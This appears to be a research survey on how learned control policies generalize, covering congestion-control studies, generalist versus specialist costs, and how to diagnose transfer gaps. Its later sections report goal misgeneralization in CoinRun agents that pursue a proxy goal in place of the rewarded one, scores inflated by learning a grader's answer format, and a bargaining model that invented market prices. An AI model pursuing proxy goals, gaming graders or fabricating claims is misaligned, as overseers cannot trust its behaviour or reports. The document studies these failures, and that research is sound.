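The search evolves sequences of link speeds and delays by mutation and recombination. Because results vary from run to run, the highest score is often due to luck. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use the last tenth of the search time to re-test the best 25 candidates, then test the winner again independently.

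They applied this to the 17 single-path congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, pairing each with every other under two scoring formulas. The searches found damaging conditions in 448 of 544 cases, and every controller had at least one substantial weakness. In some conditions, the first version of BBR sent more than five times as much data as the third. One search exposed a kernel bug that could make BBR stop sending. Decades of hand design and heavy use had not removed these weaknesses, so a fixed rule needs adversarial testing as much as a learned policy does.

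### Robust rules and unclaimed gains

The main reply to this view is that a rule can avoid disasters and still perform well below what is possible. In the Puffer trial, simple buffer-based control was hard to beat, but Fugu did better on both stalling and picture quality. *Learning to Remember* (2026) tested autoscalers on unseen traffic. The standard static rule missed large spikes entirely because it had to wait between changes. It averaged only about 1.5 replicas and was chronically short of capacity.

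Retuning the rule or choosing another may achieve some of these gains without reinforcement learning. *Vulcan* (2025) compares 17 hand-written rules for managing a data cache on 106 recorded workloads and finds that the best rule varies with the workload. A fair comparison should therefore include a rule calibrated on the generalist's training mixture and a separate rule calibrated on each family. The three-family server-scaling design already has the mixture-calibrated rule, so it needs only three more, one per family, with 12 trials each, which is far less work than training another policy.

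Operators also need both average and worst-case scores, because the controller that does better on one can do worse on the other. In Chen and colleagues' results, Illinois uses 3.1 points more of the link than Orca on random patterns, but 3.2 points less when each faces the worst pattern found for it. If those were the only two situations, Illinois would carry more data overall unless the worst case occurred at least about half the time. An operator who has promised customers at least 82% of capacity would still need Orca.

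## Whether breadth costs performance on each workload

If learned policies beat the fixed rule, an operator still has to choose between one broadly trained policy (a generalist) and several narrowly trained ones (specialists). The choice depends mostly on how much higher a specialist scores than the generalist on each workload family. Advocates of specialists expect a substantial gap on every family, while advocates of generalists expect little or none. A small example shows how both can be right.

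### Two workloads and two actions

Suppose there are two workloads, A and B, and two actions. The bold action earns 10 on A and 0 on B, and the cautious action earns 6 on both. The specialist for A acts boldly and earns 10, while the specialist for B acts cautiously and earns 6.

A generalist that can't tell A from B has to treat them alike. If they are equally likely, the bold action averages 5 and the cautious one 6, so the best generalist is cautious. Compared with the specialists, it loses 4 on A and nothing on B, and further training can't reduce that loss. Biedenkapp describes the same tendency in policies trained across many contexts without observing which one they are in. These policies avoid the worst outcomes by acting very conservatively, which lowers their average performance.

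The cost also depends on the mixture. If a share p of episodes comes from A, the bold action averages 10p, so the generalist should switch to it once p exceeds 0.6. The cost then moves to B, where it is 6. Averaged over the mixture, the breadth cost is

min(4p, 6(1 − p)),

which peaks at 2.4 when p = 0.6 and disappears when only one workload ever occurs.

If the generalist receives a correct label at the start of each episode, it can copy the right specialist and lose no performance. Suppose instead that the label is right with probability q and the workloads are equally likely. A policy that follows the label then averages 3 + 5q, which beats constant caution only if q is above 0.6. When q is 0.9, this policy averages 0.4 less than the specialist on A and 0.6 less than the specialist on B.

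A policy with memory may not need a label to identify the workload. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the reward for each step is a hundredth of the amounts above. One bold step at the start reveals the workload, because it earns a reward on A and not on B. Taking that step loses nothing on A and only 0.06 on B. But the cautious action earns the same reward on both, so a policy that never tries the bold one cannot identify the workload.

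The policy also needs only enough information about its context to act well. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) separates this from the information needed to identify the context. If A had fifty variants that all rewarded boldness, the policy would only have to distinguish A from B.

In a real experiment, imperfect training affects the breadth cost too. Let V*(j) again be the best achievable score on family j, let U(j) be the score on j of the best single policy for the whole mixture, and let G(j) be the trained generalist's score. Then

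breadth cost = [V*(j) − U(j)] + [U(j) − G(j)] − [V*(j) − R(j,j)].

The term V*(j) − U(j) is the loss from having to use one policy for every family, and it accounts for the entire loss in the two-workload example. U(j) − G(j) is the generalist's training shortfall on j, and V*(j) − R(j,j) is the specialist's. The loss from breadth therefore looks smaller when the specialist is poorly trained, and usually looks larger when the generalist is.

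### The 2014 congestion-control study

In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) measured how much performance controllers lose when they are designed for a wider range of various network properties. The controllers were produced by automated search over rules, without neural networks or modern reinforcement learning, so the figures are a weak guide to current methods. The experimental design is still a good model because it widens one factor at a time, tests far outside the narrow training ranges, and compares most of the results with an upper bound.

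The search program, Remy, comes from Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*. In the 2014 version, each sender keeps four running measurements:

- the average time between recent acknowledgments, the receipts that come back for delivered packets
- the same average over a longer period
- the average time between the sending of the packets those receipts refer to
- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest one so far.

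Each rule sets the sender's response to a region of possible measurements. It can multiply or add to the number of packets allowed in transit, and it sets a minimum gap between packets. Remy starts with one rule for all situations and simulates it on networks drawn from the training range to find the best response. It then splits the rule's region into smaller ones, finds the best response for each, and keeps splitting the most-used rule. Most of the 2014 protocols stopped improving within a year of processor time, or about five days on the researchers' 80-core machine.

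The search maximizes the sum, over all connections, of

log(throughput) − δ log(delay),

where δ sets the importance of delay relative to throughput. Because of the logarithm, halving one connection's throughput is worthwhile if it more than doubles another's.

The upper bound is the performance of a hypothetical "omniscient" protocol that is given the speed of every link and the times when each sender starts and stops. It immediately gives every active sender a fair share and never lets a queue build up. No real sender has this information, so even the best possible protocol may fall short of the bound. In a first test, with two senders on a link whose properties Remy was given in advance, the Remy protocol came within 5% of the bound on throughput and 10% on delay.

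The researchers then designed protocols for narrow and wide ranges of each factor. They tested every protocol in ns-2, a different simulator from the one used in the search.

| Factor | Training ranges | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed (megabits a second) | 22–44, 10–100, 3.2–320, 1–1,000 | 1–1,000 |
| Number of senders | 1–2, 1–10, 1–20, 1–50, 1–100 | 1–100 |
| Minimum round-trip time (milliseconds) | exactly 150, 145–155, 140–160, 50–250 | 1–300 |
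| Competing traffic | own kind only, or own kind and a TCP-like rival | both |

### Four different costs

Designing for a wide range of link speeds reduced performance only slightly. On links of 22–44 megabits a second, the protocol designed for a thousand-fold range of speeds came within 3% of the throughput of the protocol designed for those links. Its queueing delay was 46% higher, but this may have little effect on the objective, which counts the time for the whole trip and not just the queue. If queues added 10 milliseconds to a 150-millisecond trip, for example, a 46% increase would lengthen the total by less than 3%. The thousand-fold protocol also matched or beat Cubic at every speed tested, while the narrower protocols deteriorated outside their own ranges.

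Part of the extra delay may come from having few training examples in this range. Each protocol trained on 100 link speeds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so only about ten of the speeds used to train the thousand-fold protocol fell between 22 and 44.

Designing for a wide range of sender counts reduced performance more. The protocol designed for up to 100 senders came close to the omniscient bound over most of that range, but lost throughput when there were only a few senders. The protocol designed for one or two senders did very badly with 100. Long queues built up when the link's buffer was unlimited, and when it was limited, the senders retransmitted more packets than they sent for the first time.

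A protocol needed only a little variety in the round-trip times it was designed for to work across the whole test range, from 1 to 300 milliseconds. The protocol designed for exactly 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 but failed badly below 50. The one designed for 145–155 milliseconds worked about as well across the whole range as the one designed for 50–250.

Training a protocol with competing traffic improved its performance only when that traffic was present. Against an older kind of TCP that fills queues until packets are lost, a protocol trained with this competitor got 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than one trained without it. When each protocol shared the link only with its own kind, the one trained with the competitor had more than twice the queueing delay and no more throughput. Similarly, when the researchers designed two protocols to share a link, one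 for high throughput and one for low delay, the high-throughput protocol became less aggressive and lost throughput even when the other was absent.

Another test changed the layout of the network. On a path with two bottlenecks, a protocol designed for paths with one had 17% lower throughput than a protocol designed for both bottlenecks. It still averaged about seven times Cubic's throughput.

### What the senders could observe

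Sivaraman and colleagues explain that preparing for many senders reduces performance because a sender should take spare capacity slowly on a crowded link but quickly on a quiet one. These behaviours correspond closely to the cautious and bold actions in the two-workload example. The researchers don't analyse how well a sender could tell which situation it was in, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

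Link speed should be fairly easy to detect. When a link is busy, acknowledgments return at about the rate the link delivers packets, so their spacing reflects the link's speed. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed each of the four measurements in turn and designed a new protocol without it. Every removal hurt performance, and removing the short-term spacing of acknowledgments hurt it most. This fits the explanation, but they didn't repeat the removals for wide and narrow speed ranges. If the explanation is right, losing that measurement should hurt the thousand-fold protocol much more than the two-fold one.

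The number of senders is harder to detect than link speed. Widely spaced acknowledgments can come from a slow link or a crowded one. The link in this experiment always ran at 15 megabits a second, so a sender could in principle have inferred how many others were sharing it. But each sender was active for only about a second at a time, which is fewer than seven round trips, and the number of active senders kept changing. By the time a sender had a good estimate, its turn might be nearly over or the estimate out of date. Short turns can't be the whole explanation, because turns and round trips were just as long in the link-speed experiment. Link speed may be easier to detect because it stays the same from one moment to the next.

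The results for round-trip time probably have another cause: different round-trip times don't call for very different behaviour. None of the four measurements is the round-trip time itself. One is the ratio of the latest round trip to the shortest, which equals 1 on any path without a queue, so short and long paths look alike in that respect. This helps if the same response suits both. The protocol designed for exactly 150 milliseconds may have failed on short paths because its rules depended on one particular timing, and designing for a range of only 10 milliseconds was apparently enough to prevent that.

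The protocol trained with a rival seems to have been partly able to detect when the rival was present. Compared with the protocol trained without a rival, it kept longer queues when alone and shorter ones when the rival was active. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that it was not simply more aggressive. It adapted to the traffic, but not enough to avoid the extra delay when no rival was present.

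Search quality could also explain some of the differences. The researchers caution that Remy's protocols are only proxies for the best possible ones, that a better design tool might change the results, and that the simulated networks were deliberately simple. Wide ranges also took longer to search. But the protocol for up to 100 senders came close to the omniscient bound over most of its range, so its poor results with few senders are unlikely to reflect a general failure of the search.

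### Breadth costs in recent studies

In recent studies, policies trained on several workloads mostly perform slightly worse than specialists on the specialists' own workloads, and some perform better. Jestel and colleagues' robot-navigation generalist scored 0.4 percentage points below the open-floor specialist on open floors and 1.6 points above the maze specialist in mazes. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), a drone policy trained on many camera layouts had a success rate 2% below that of single-layout specialists, which were trained until they stopped improving. On uniform maps of the travelling salesman problem, Yi and colleagues measured an optimality gap of 1.02% for a routing model trained on several address patterns and 0.88% for one trained only on uniform maps. Single-task experts slightly outscored multi-task policies in *Reinforcement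 Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. Green and colleagues' drone-racing generalist was 18% slower than the track specialists. Park and colleagues' mixed dispatch policy beat the specialist by $261 a day on the specialist's own schedules.

These fields can't be reliably ranked by how much breadth reduces performance, because the routing models differ in more than their training maps, the racing figure includes imperfect transfer to new tracks, and the negative pumped-storage figure suggests that the specialist was poorly trained.

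Several of these policies can observe most of what distinguishes one task from another. The routing network receives the whole map, the robot receives a written instruction and camera images, and the racing drone receives the positions of the next two gates. Green and colleagues also trained a drone policy with memory, and its best generalization score was 13% lower than that of the policy without memory. They suggest that the drone's observations already contain nearly everything it needs. The two-workload example predicts that breadth will reduce performance only slightly in such cases, but none of these comparisons tested whether hiding the information would increase the loss.

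### Hiding and revealing the context

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* comes closest to that test. The researchers trained policies on control tasks where one policy can suit every context and on others where the contexts conflict, usually because a motor may be reversed or two controls swapped. Each policy was trained on 20 contexts using the same procedure and ten random seeds. Some received no information about the context, some received the context as an extra input, and some had to infer it from recent experience.

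The table gives their scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Where a method had several versions, it shows the simplest one.

| Information about the context | One policy suits all contexts | Contexts conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Given | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Inferred from recent steps | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Telling the policy its context made no difference when one policy could suit every context, but raised the score by 0.33 when contexts conflicted. A policy that inferred the context gained almost as much. This is strong evidence that a policy can score much lower when it cannot identify the workload, and that it can often infer the workload without being told.

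The study trained no specialists, so it can't give the breadth cost. It does show how much the cost changed. Two generalists on the same family have the same specialist as their reference, so

[R(j,j) − G_hidden(j)] − [R(j,j) − G_given(j)] = G_given(j) − G_hidden(j).

Revealing the context therefore reduced the performance lost to breadth by about 0.33 on the conflicting tasks, whatever specialists would have scored. But these scores combine training contexts with new ones, so part of the gain may be better transfer to new contexts. The remaining loss is also unknown. A specialist for each context might have scored 0.75 or 0.95, and those two scores would support opposite conclusions about whether breadth reduces performance.

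### An experiment to settle the question

An experiment to settle whether breadth reduces performance would vary how well the policy can observe its workload, keep training effort fixed, and include specialists. Congestion control is a suitable setting because varying the number of senders has already produced a clear conflict there.

The experimenter could use three workload families, with 1–2, 3–4 and 50–100 senders on a link. One generalist trains on the first and last of these, which should conflict strongly, and another on the first two, which should conflict much less. Every policy has an extra input for a label that names the family. For the generalists, the label comes in three versions:

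- right half the time, so that it carries no information
- right three-quarters of the time
- always right.

The network, number of inputs, tuning trials and training steps per family stay the same throughout. Each specialist always gets the correct label, which adds no information.

If poor observability is the main reason generalists perform worse than specialists, the performance gap for the strongly conflicting pair should shrink towards zero as the label improves. In the two-workload example, the average gaps for the three versions would be 2, 1.25 and 0. If the main reason is that the families compete for training time or network capacity, much of the gap should remain even with a perfect label. Training the generalist with the perfect label for longer, and separately enlarging its network, would help to show whether training time or network capacity is scarce.

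A small loss in performance with the uninformative label would be harder to interpret. The generalist might do well without a useful label because one behaviour suits both families, or because long queues reveal the crowded links. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. Telling the agent about the wind may add little because the wind is weak, or because the agent's position already reveals it.

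An experimenter can check whether the generalist identifies the family by training a separate classifier to guess the family from the generalist's ordinary inputs. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the generalist probably isn't identifying the family either, and one behaviour must suit both. If the classifier succeeds, the experimenter can scramble the inputs the classifier relied on and see whether the generalist's score falls. Testing each specialist on the other family wouldn't settle the question, because a specialist can fail there even when a single policy could handle both, as the protocol designed for exactly 150 milliseconds did on short paths.

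With 20 runs of each policy, the design needs 120 generalists and 60 specialists. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, 20 runs per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two versions of the label. Smaller differences would need more runs.

A perfect label would also make the specialists easier to use, because the operator could switch between them by label. A generalist that matches them would then save the operator from maintaining several policies, but wouldn't perform better on those families. The generalist's advantage would be greatest where no label exists and the policy has to identify the workload from its observations, since specialists would need a separate system to do that.

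## What a transfer gap reveals about what a policy has learned

A server-scaling policy may do badly on a new kind of traffic for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. More training won't help if the traffic is too hard for any policy, and it may be unnecessary if the policy is just receiving response times in the wrong units. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter needs follow-up tests.

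### Five causes of a low score

| Cause | Example in server scaling | Follow-up test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder workload | Spikes arrive faster than any policy can add replicas | Train a specialist on the new traffic | The specialist does about as badly |
| Unfamiliar interface | Response times arrive in seconds instead of milliseconds | Keep the traffic and restore the old format | The score recovers |
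| Missing skill | The policy never learned to add replicas several steps in a row | Fine-tune the policy briefly and compare it with a new policy trained from scratch | It learns no faster than the new policy |
| Cue that no longer holds | The policy treats every rise in traffic as the start of a long climb | Change the cue and leave everything else alone | The behaviour follows the cue |
| Different goal | The policy keeps processor load steady even when responses are slow | Create cases where the two goals conflict, and score both | It does well on the wrong goal and badly on the right one |

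The causes can overlap. For example, a policy may pursue the wrong goal because a misleading cue always accompanied the reward in training.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether altered workloads were simply harder in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so that they could change one feature at a time before play began. In one example, filling in a single segment in advance cut the trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude, although it left the board slightly closer to completion. They also trained a separate agent on each kind of altered board. The agent trained on boards with one to four segments already filled earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, so these boards aren't hard enough to explain such a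 large drop. The original agent mostly stood still on them, which looks more like lost skill than pursuit of another goal.

The same check can mislead if the specialist was poorly trained. On boards with some enemies removed, the specialist earned only 14% of the original agent's usual reward. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so moves that work against five of them should work about as well against fewer. The low score therefore probably reflects poor training rather than a harder game.

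Xi and colleagues attribute the drop in WebShop scores after BabyAI training to the model's learned reliance on lists of valid actions. This explanation concerns the interface, and adding such lists to WebShop would test it.

The fine-tuning test follows a definition that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offer provisionally in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well takes little training compared with learning the task from scratch.

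### The relocated coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun to separate failures of skill from failures of goal. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

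Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy keeps its skills on a new workload but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. "Goal" here describes the policy's behaviour and doesn't imply that the network represents a goal internally.

An agent that falls into lava and an agent that runs past the coin both get no reward, so Langosco and colleagues scored the two failures separately. They tested skill on levels like those used in training, and counted a failure if the agent died or got stuck. To test whether the agent was pursuing the coin, they moved it and counted a failure if the agent missed it and reached the end of the level.

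Levels like those used in training may not test every skill needed to reach a relocated coin, such as turning back. Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter on this point because it requires the policy to be capable of the intended task on the new workload.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would reach a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

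Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly identical rewards whether the relocated coin was visible or not, which is strong evidence that these agents reached the coin mostly by accident.

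### How much variety changes the result

Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, had randomly placed coins. More randomization reduced this further. Because these agents had trained on relocated coins, the test no longer used a held-out workload, but the result shows how few informative examples they needed to improve.

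Shah and colleagues varied the position in another way, by placing coins within the last 20% of the level. Agents trained on these levels also collected coins outside that range. Although the range was narrow, about two-thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end, because positions came in steps of 10% of the level's length.

Small changes to the training environments don't always change what a policy learns. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze and gradually enlarged the corner region where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner is still a good way to find cheese that is always near it.

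It may also be hard to foresee what variety a policy needs in training. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because those episodes included periods without monsters.

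### A trained agent and a random one

The number of coins collected can be misleading by itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that chose at random among moves to the right.

With so many levels, the 3.63-point difference is about 12 standard errors, so the choice of levels can't explain it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the agent had the coin visible behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

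Goal misgeneralization requires a competent agent, and a coin count so close to a random policy's is poor evidence of competence. How often each policy reaches the end of a level would be a better measure, because a policy must survive every obstacle to get there.

An invisible coin is a better baseline than a random policy for learning about the agent's goal. The same agent plays the same levels with and without a visible coin, so its skill stays constant. A random policy differs from the trained one in both skill and goal.

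Armstrong and colleagues also report something close to a fine-tuning test. They used ACE, their proprietary method, on 50 levels with relocated coins and no reward, and it produced two candidate goals that fitted the training data, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. In the main version, a person compared two images and picked the correct goal. The agent then trained on ACE's estimate of the coin reward for another 100,000 steps, 0.05% as many as in its original training. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and turned back for it in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall.

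A small amount of training helped, which suggests that the original failure came partly from the policy pursuing the wrong goal rather than lacking skill. It is unclear how much of the failure this explains without a specialist trained on relocated coins to show what score is achievable.

### Telling a cue from a goal

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the wall or just always moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

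They also tested whether colour or shape mattered more to an agent. They trained it to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more. Either choice would have been consistent with the reward, because nothing in training had indicated which cue the designers cared about.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether behaviour is directed at a goal. Let τ be a trajectory, the path that a policy takes. An "agent" explanation treats τ as an attempt to earn some reward R, while a "device" explanation treats it as the output of a fixed table of reactions d. Each explanation averages over the possibilities with prior weights η:

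p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over reaction tables d.

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, the formula gave a probability above 99.9% that the behaviour was goal-directed for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test used paths generated by rule instead of paths from trained policies, so it shows only that the formula can separate clear cases. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, where there are too many possible rewards and reactions to consider.

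*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check. The researchers test competence on levels where the intended goal and a suspected proxy don't conflict. On levels where they do, the researchers measure the true return and the proxy return, which is what the policy would have earned if the proxy had been the reward. A competent policy with a low true return and a high proxy return is probably pursuing the proxy. If both returns are low, the policy has probably lost its skill on those levels. The check depends on guessing a suitable proxy, and several may fit. For example, "move right" and "go to the wall" predict the same behaviour unless the wall is removed.

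A score well below a random policy's can also suggest that a policy has kept its skills but learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Both are transfer failures, but in the first the agent could still follow its partner around obstacles.

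### A learned habit that stopped at number problems

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) changes a task step by step to find where a learned behaviour stops working. In the basic game, 60 balls in eight colours arrive one at a time, and the model may keep up to three colours. Keeping a colour earns one point for the current ball and one for every later ball of that colour. Three colours are common and five are rare, so it is usually better to wait until a colour appears again before keeping it.

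Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, was trained on this game with PPO. Its premature commitment, the share of keeps made on a colour's first appearance, fell from 74% to 6%. The model was then tested on other versions of the game with the same underlying sequences.

| Version | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls, written reply (the training version) | 74 | 6 |
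| Coins, arrows or potions, written reply | 65 | 3 |
| Collecting items, reply through a software tool | 87 | 33 |
| Number problems, reply through a software tool | 62 | 69 |
| Number problems, with code required to claim a type | 76 | 67 |
| Number problems, with working scripts to reuse | 91 | 95 |

The learned behaviour transferred to new wording but did not clearly transfer to number problems. On those problems, the estimated effect of training was +7 points (95% interval −17 to +30), so a moderate benefit is still possible.

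The result for the software tool is weak evidence that the behaviour carried over to the new interface. The model made no tool call in about 70% of turns, and Wang and Xu counted these turns as passes, which makes the model look more patient than it was.

Two explanations for the breakdown remain plausible. The learned rule may depend on the language of collecting things, or the model may not notice when a type of problem appears again, since it has to infer the type from the problem instead of seeing a colour. Wang and Xu found that models rarely applied a solution to the wrong type, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Printing each problem's type beside it would be a better test. If premature commitment then fell, that would show that the model had been failing to recognise the types.

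On the original game, the model learned to do more than keep fewer colours. Before training, it kept a colour on 58% of first appearances and 57% of second ones. After training, it did so on 3% of first appearances and 60% of second ones, as expected if it was waiting for a repeat. Its score rose only from 74.8% to 79.6% of the best possible, a difference that could be chance, so comparing scores alone could easily have missed the new behaviour.

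The benchmark also shows that a model can have a skill and fail to use it. Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 made no premature commitments on number problems when it only had to claim or skip each type. When it also had to supply code to claim a type, 92% of its commitments were premature. The problems were the same, so the model could wait for a repeat, but something about having to write code stopped it from doing so.

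### What gains from training elsewhere can show

Positive transfer can also be interpreted in several ways. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* introduced Guru, a dataset covering six kinds of reasoning, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores on mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what code will do, and questions about tables improved much less unless the training problems came from the same domain.

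The researchers hypothesize that pretraining had already covered mathematics, programming and science well, so reinforcement learning in any domain could bring out existing ability. They suggest that the other domains were less familiar and the models had to learn new skills. They inferred this familiarity from others' reports about pretraining and didn't measure it.

Gains in several domains could also come from learning the output format. Many of the graders check for the final answer in a set place, such as a box or a tag. A model that learns to put its answer there can score higher without reasoning any better, as may have happened with one of the programming models in *Breaking Barriers*.

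To guard against this, the researchers trained each model until its validation score levelled off and used the same system prompt throughout. They also found a similar pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model, which was already better at following instructions. These steps make it fairer to compare one trained model with another, since all of them have had time to learn the format. But a model's gain over the base policy may still come partly from learning the format.

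A better control would be a model rewarded only for answering in the required format. Its score could replace B(j) in the recovered share, which would then measure only what training adds beyond format. Earlier work cited by the researchers comes close to such a control: Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. A model trained on logic puzzles may therefore improve at mathematics for reasons unrelated to logic.

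Another possible explanation is that some of the supposedly unfamiliar domains gain little because their tasks are hard for these models. Within mathematics and programming, easier benchmarks gained more from training elsewhere than hard ones did, and the hardest tasks in the study barely improved. The researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by its average score across all the test tasks, which probably makes transfer look better.

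The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When the smaller model was trained on mainly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture of difficulties, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval's fairly easy programming problems fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Both training sets were mathematics, so the training domain alone doesn't determine what transfers.

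Giving the base policy many attempts is a more direct test of whether training brings out existing ability. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the base policy catches up with the trained one when both are given many attempts per problem, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up at 64 attempts, while the larger one never did. On logic-grid puzzles, training extended what both models could solve, which suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing ability.

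However, training in this test covered all six domains. To find out whether gains from training on other domains come from existing ability, the experimenter would need the same curves for a model trained on, say, logic alone and tested on mathematics.

### Two price-bargaining environments

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, the largest gains from training in a different environment were between Craigslist and Marketplace, the two price-bargaining environments. The specialists' scores in the environments they were trained on show which direction transferred better.

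| Test environment | Base policy | Trained on the other environment | Specialist | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.491 | 0.838 | 48% |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.502 | 0.583 | 69% |

The researchers describe training on Craigslist and testing on Marketplace as the stronger direction because it produced the larger raw gain, but the opposite direction had the larger recovered share.

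The transcripts suggest that the specialists learned a shared bargaining skill. In Craigslist, the untrained buyer opened below its own target price in 3% of games, while the specialist did so in 78%. In Marketplace, training lowered the average opening offer from 96% of the buyer's limit to 36%. The untrained buyer also revealed its limit or budget in 62% of opening messages, while the specialist almost never did. But these transcripts show each specialist in its own environment, so they are evidence that both environments reward the same habits, not that the habits transferred. The transcripts of the Craigslist specialist bargaining in Marketplace would show whether they did.

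Much of the apparent transfer may also have come from imitation, because the Craigslist specialist learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. A model trained only on Craigslist demonstrations scored 0.444 in Marketplace. If the specialist started from that checkpoint, imitation accounts for 0.270 of its 0.317 gain in Marketplace, or 85%. Reinforcement learning then raised the Craigslist score from 0.397 to 0.583 but the Marketplace score only from 0.444 to 0.491.

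### Why the size of a gap is not enough

A small transfer gap may mean that the same flawed cue works in both workload families. If a proxy reward R′ equals the true reward R in every context of both families, a policy that maximizes R′ will do as well on them as one that maximizes R, and no number of extra tests on those families will distinguish the two policies. The small gap in CoinRun after training on many levels is an example, because the coin was always on the right.

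The Craigslist policy may have learned a flawed habit of this kind. It often cited market prices, although the environment supplied none, and the researchers found that some were invented. If simulated sellers in both environments gave way to such claims, the habit would transfer perfectly but could still fail with a seller who checked them.

A large gap doesn't show what caused it either. In the same study, training on the Calendar environment, where the model negotiates meeting times, lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. The same drop could occur if the policy had become too willing to agree, lost some skill at handling prices, or picked up a style of message that works badly with sellers.

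### Combining behavioural tests with inspection

Looking inside a model can help choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour, but it can also mislead. PPO trains the policy alongside a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference.

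This is consistent with the agent ignoring the coin. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, while the policy went straight through the wall when it could. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Maps of which pixels influenced the critic were also hard to interpret, because they highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the coin could still have mattered.

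Inspection can also provide evidence about missing skill. Witty and colleagues compared the Amidar agent's internal responses to altered boards with its responses to training boards. The agent did worst on the boards that produced internal responses furthest from any in training, and it overestimated how much reward it would earn on altered boards. This suggests that the network did not represent these boards as similar to familiar ones. But this is only a correlation, and an unusual internal response could be a side effect of whatever caused the failure.

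Changing the model's internal signals gives stronger evidence than observing them. For the CoinRun agent, an experimenter could look for a signal in the policy network that tracks the coin's position and then remove it. If the agent ignores the coin, removing the signal should make no difference. If the agent has been briefly trained with relocated coins, removing the signal should make it miss coins again but still cross obstacles as well as before. If it also got worse at crossing obstacles, the signal would be doing more than tracking the coin.

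Training experiments and behavioural tests would together make a convincing diagnosis. A specialist trained on relocated coins would show that the levels are solvable, and fine-tuning the original agent would show whether it already had most of the skills. The invisible-coin test checks whether the coin affects the agent's behaviour, and the permeable-wall test checks what the agent pursues instead. The original observations and controls stay the same throughout, so the interface can't explain the transfer gap.

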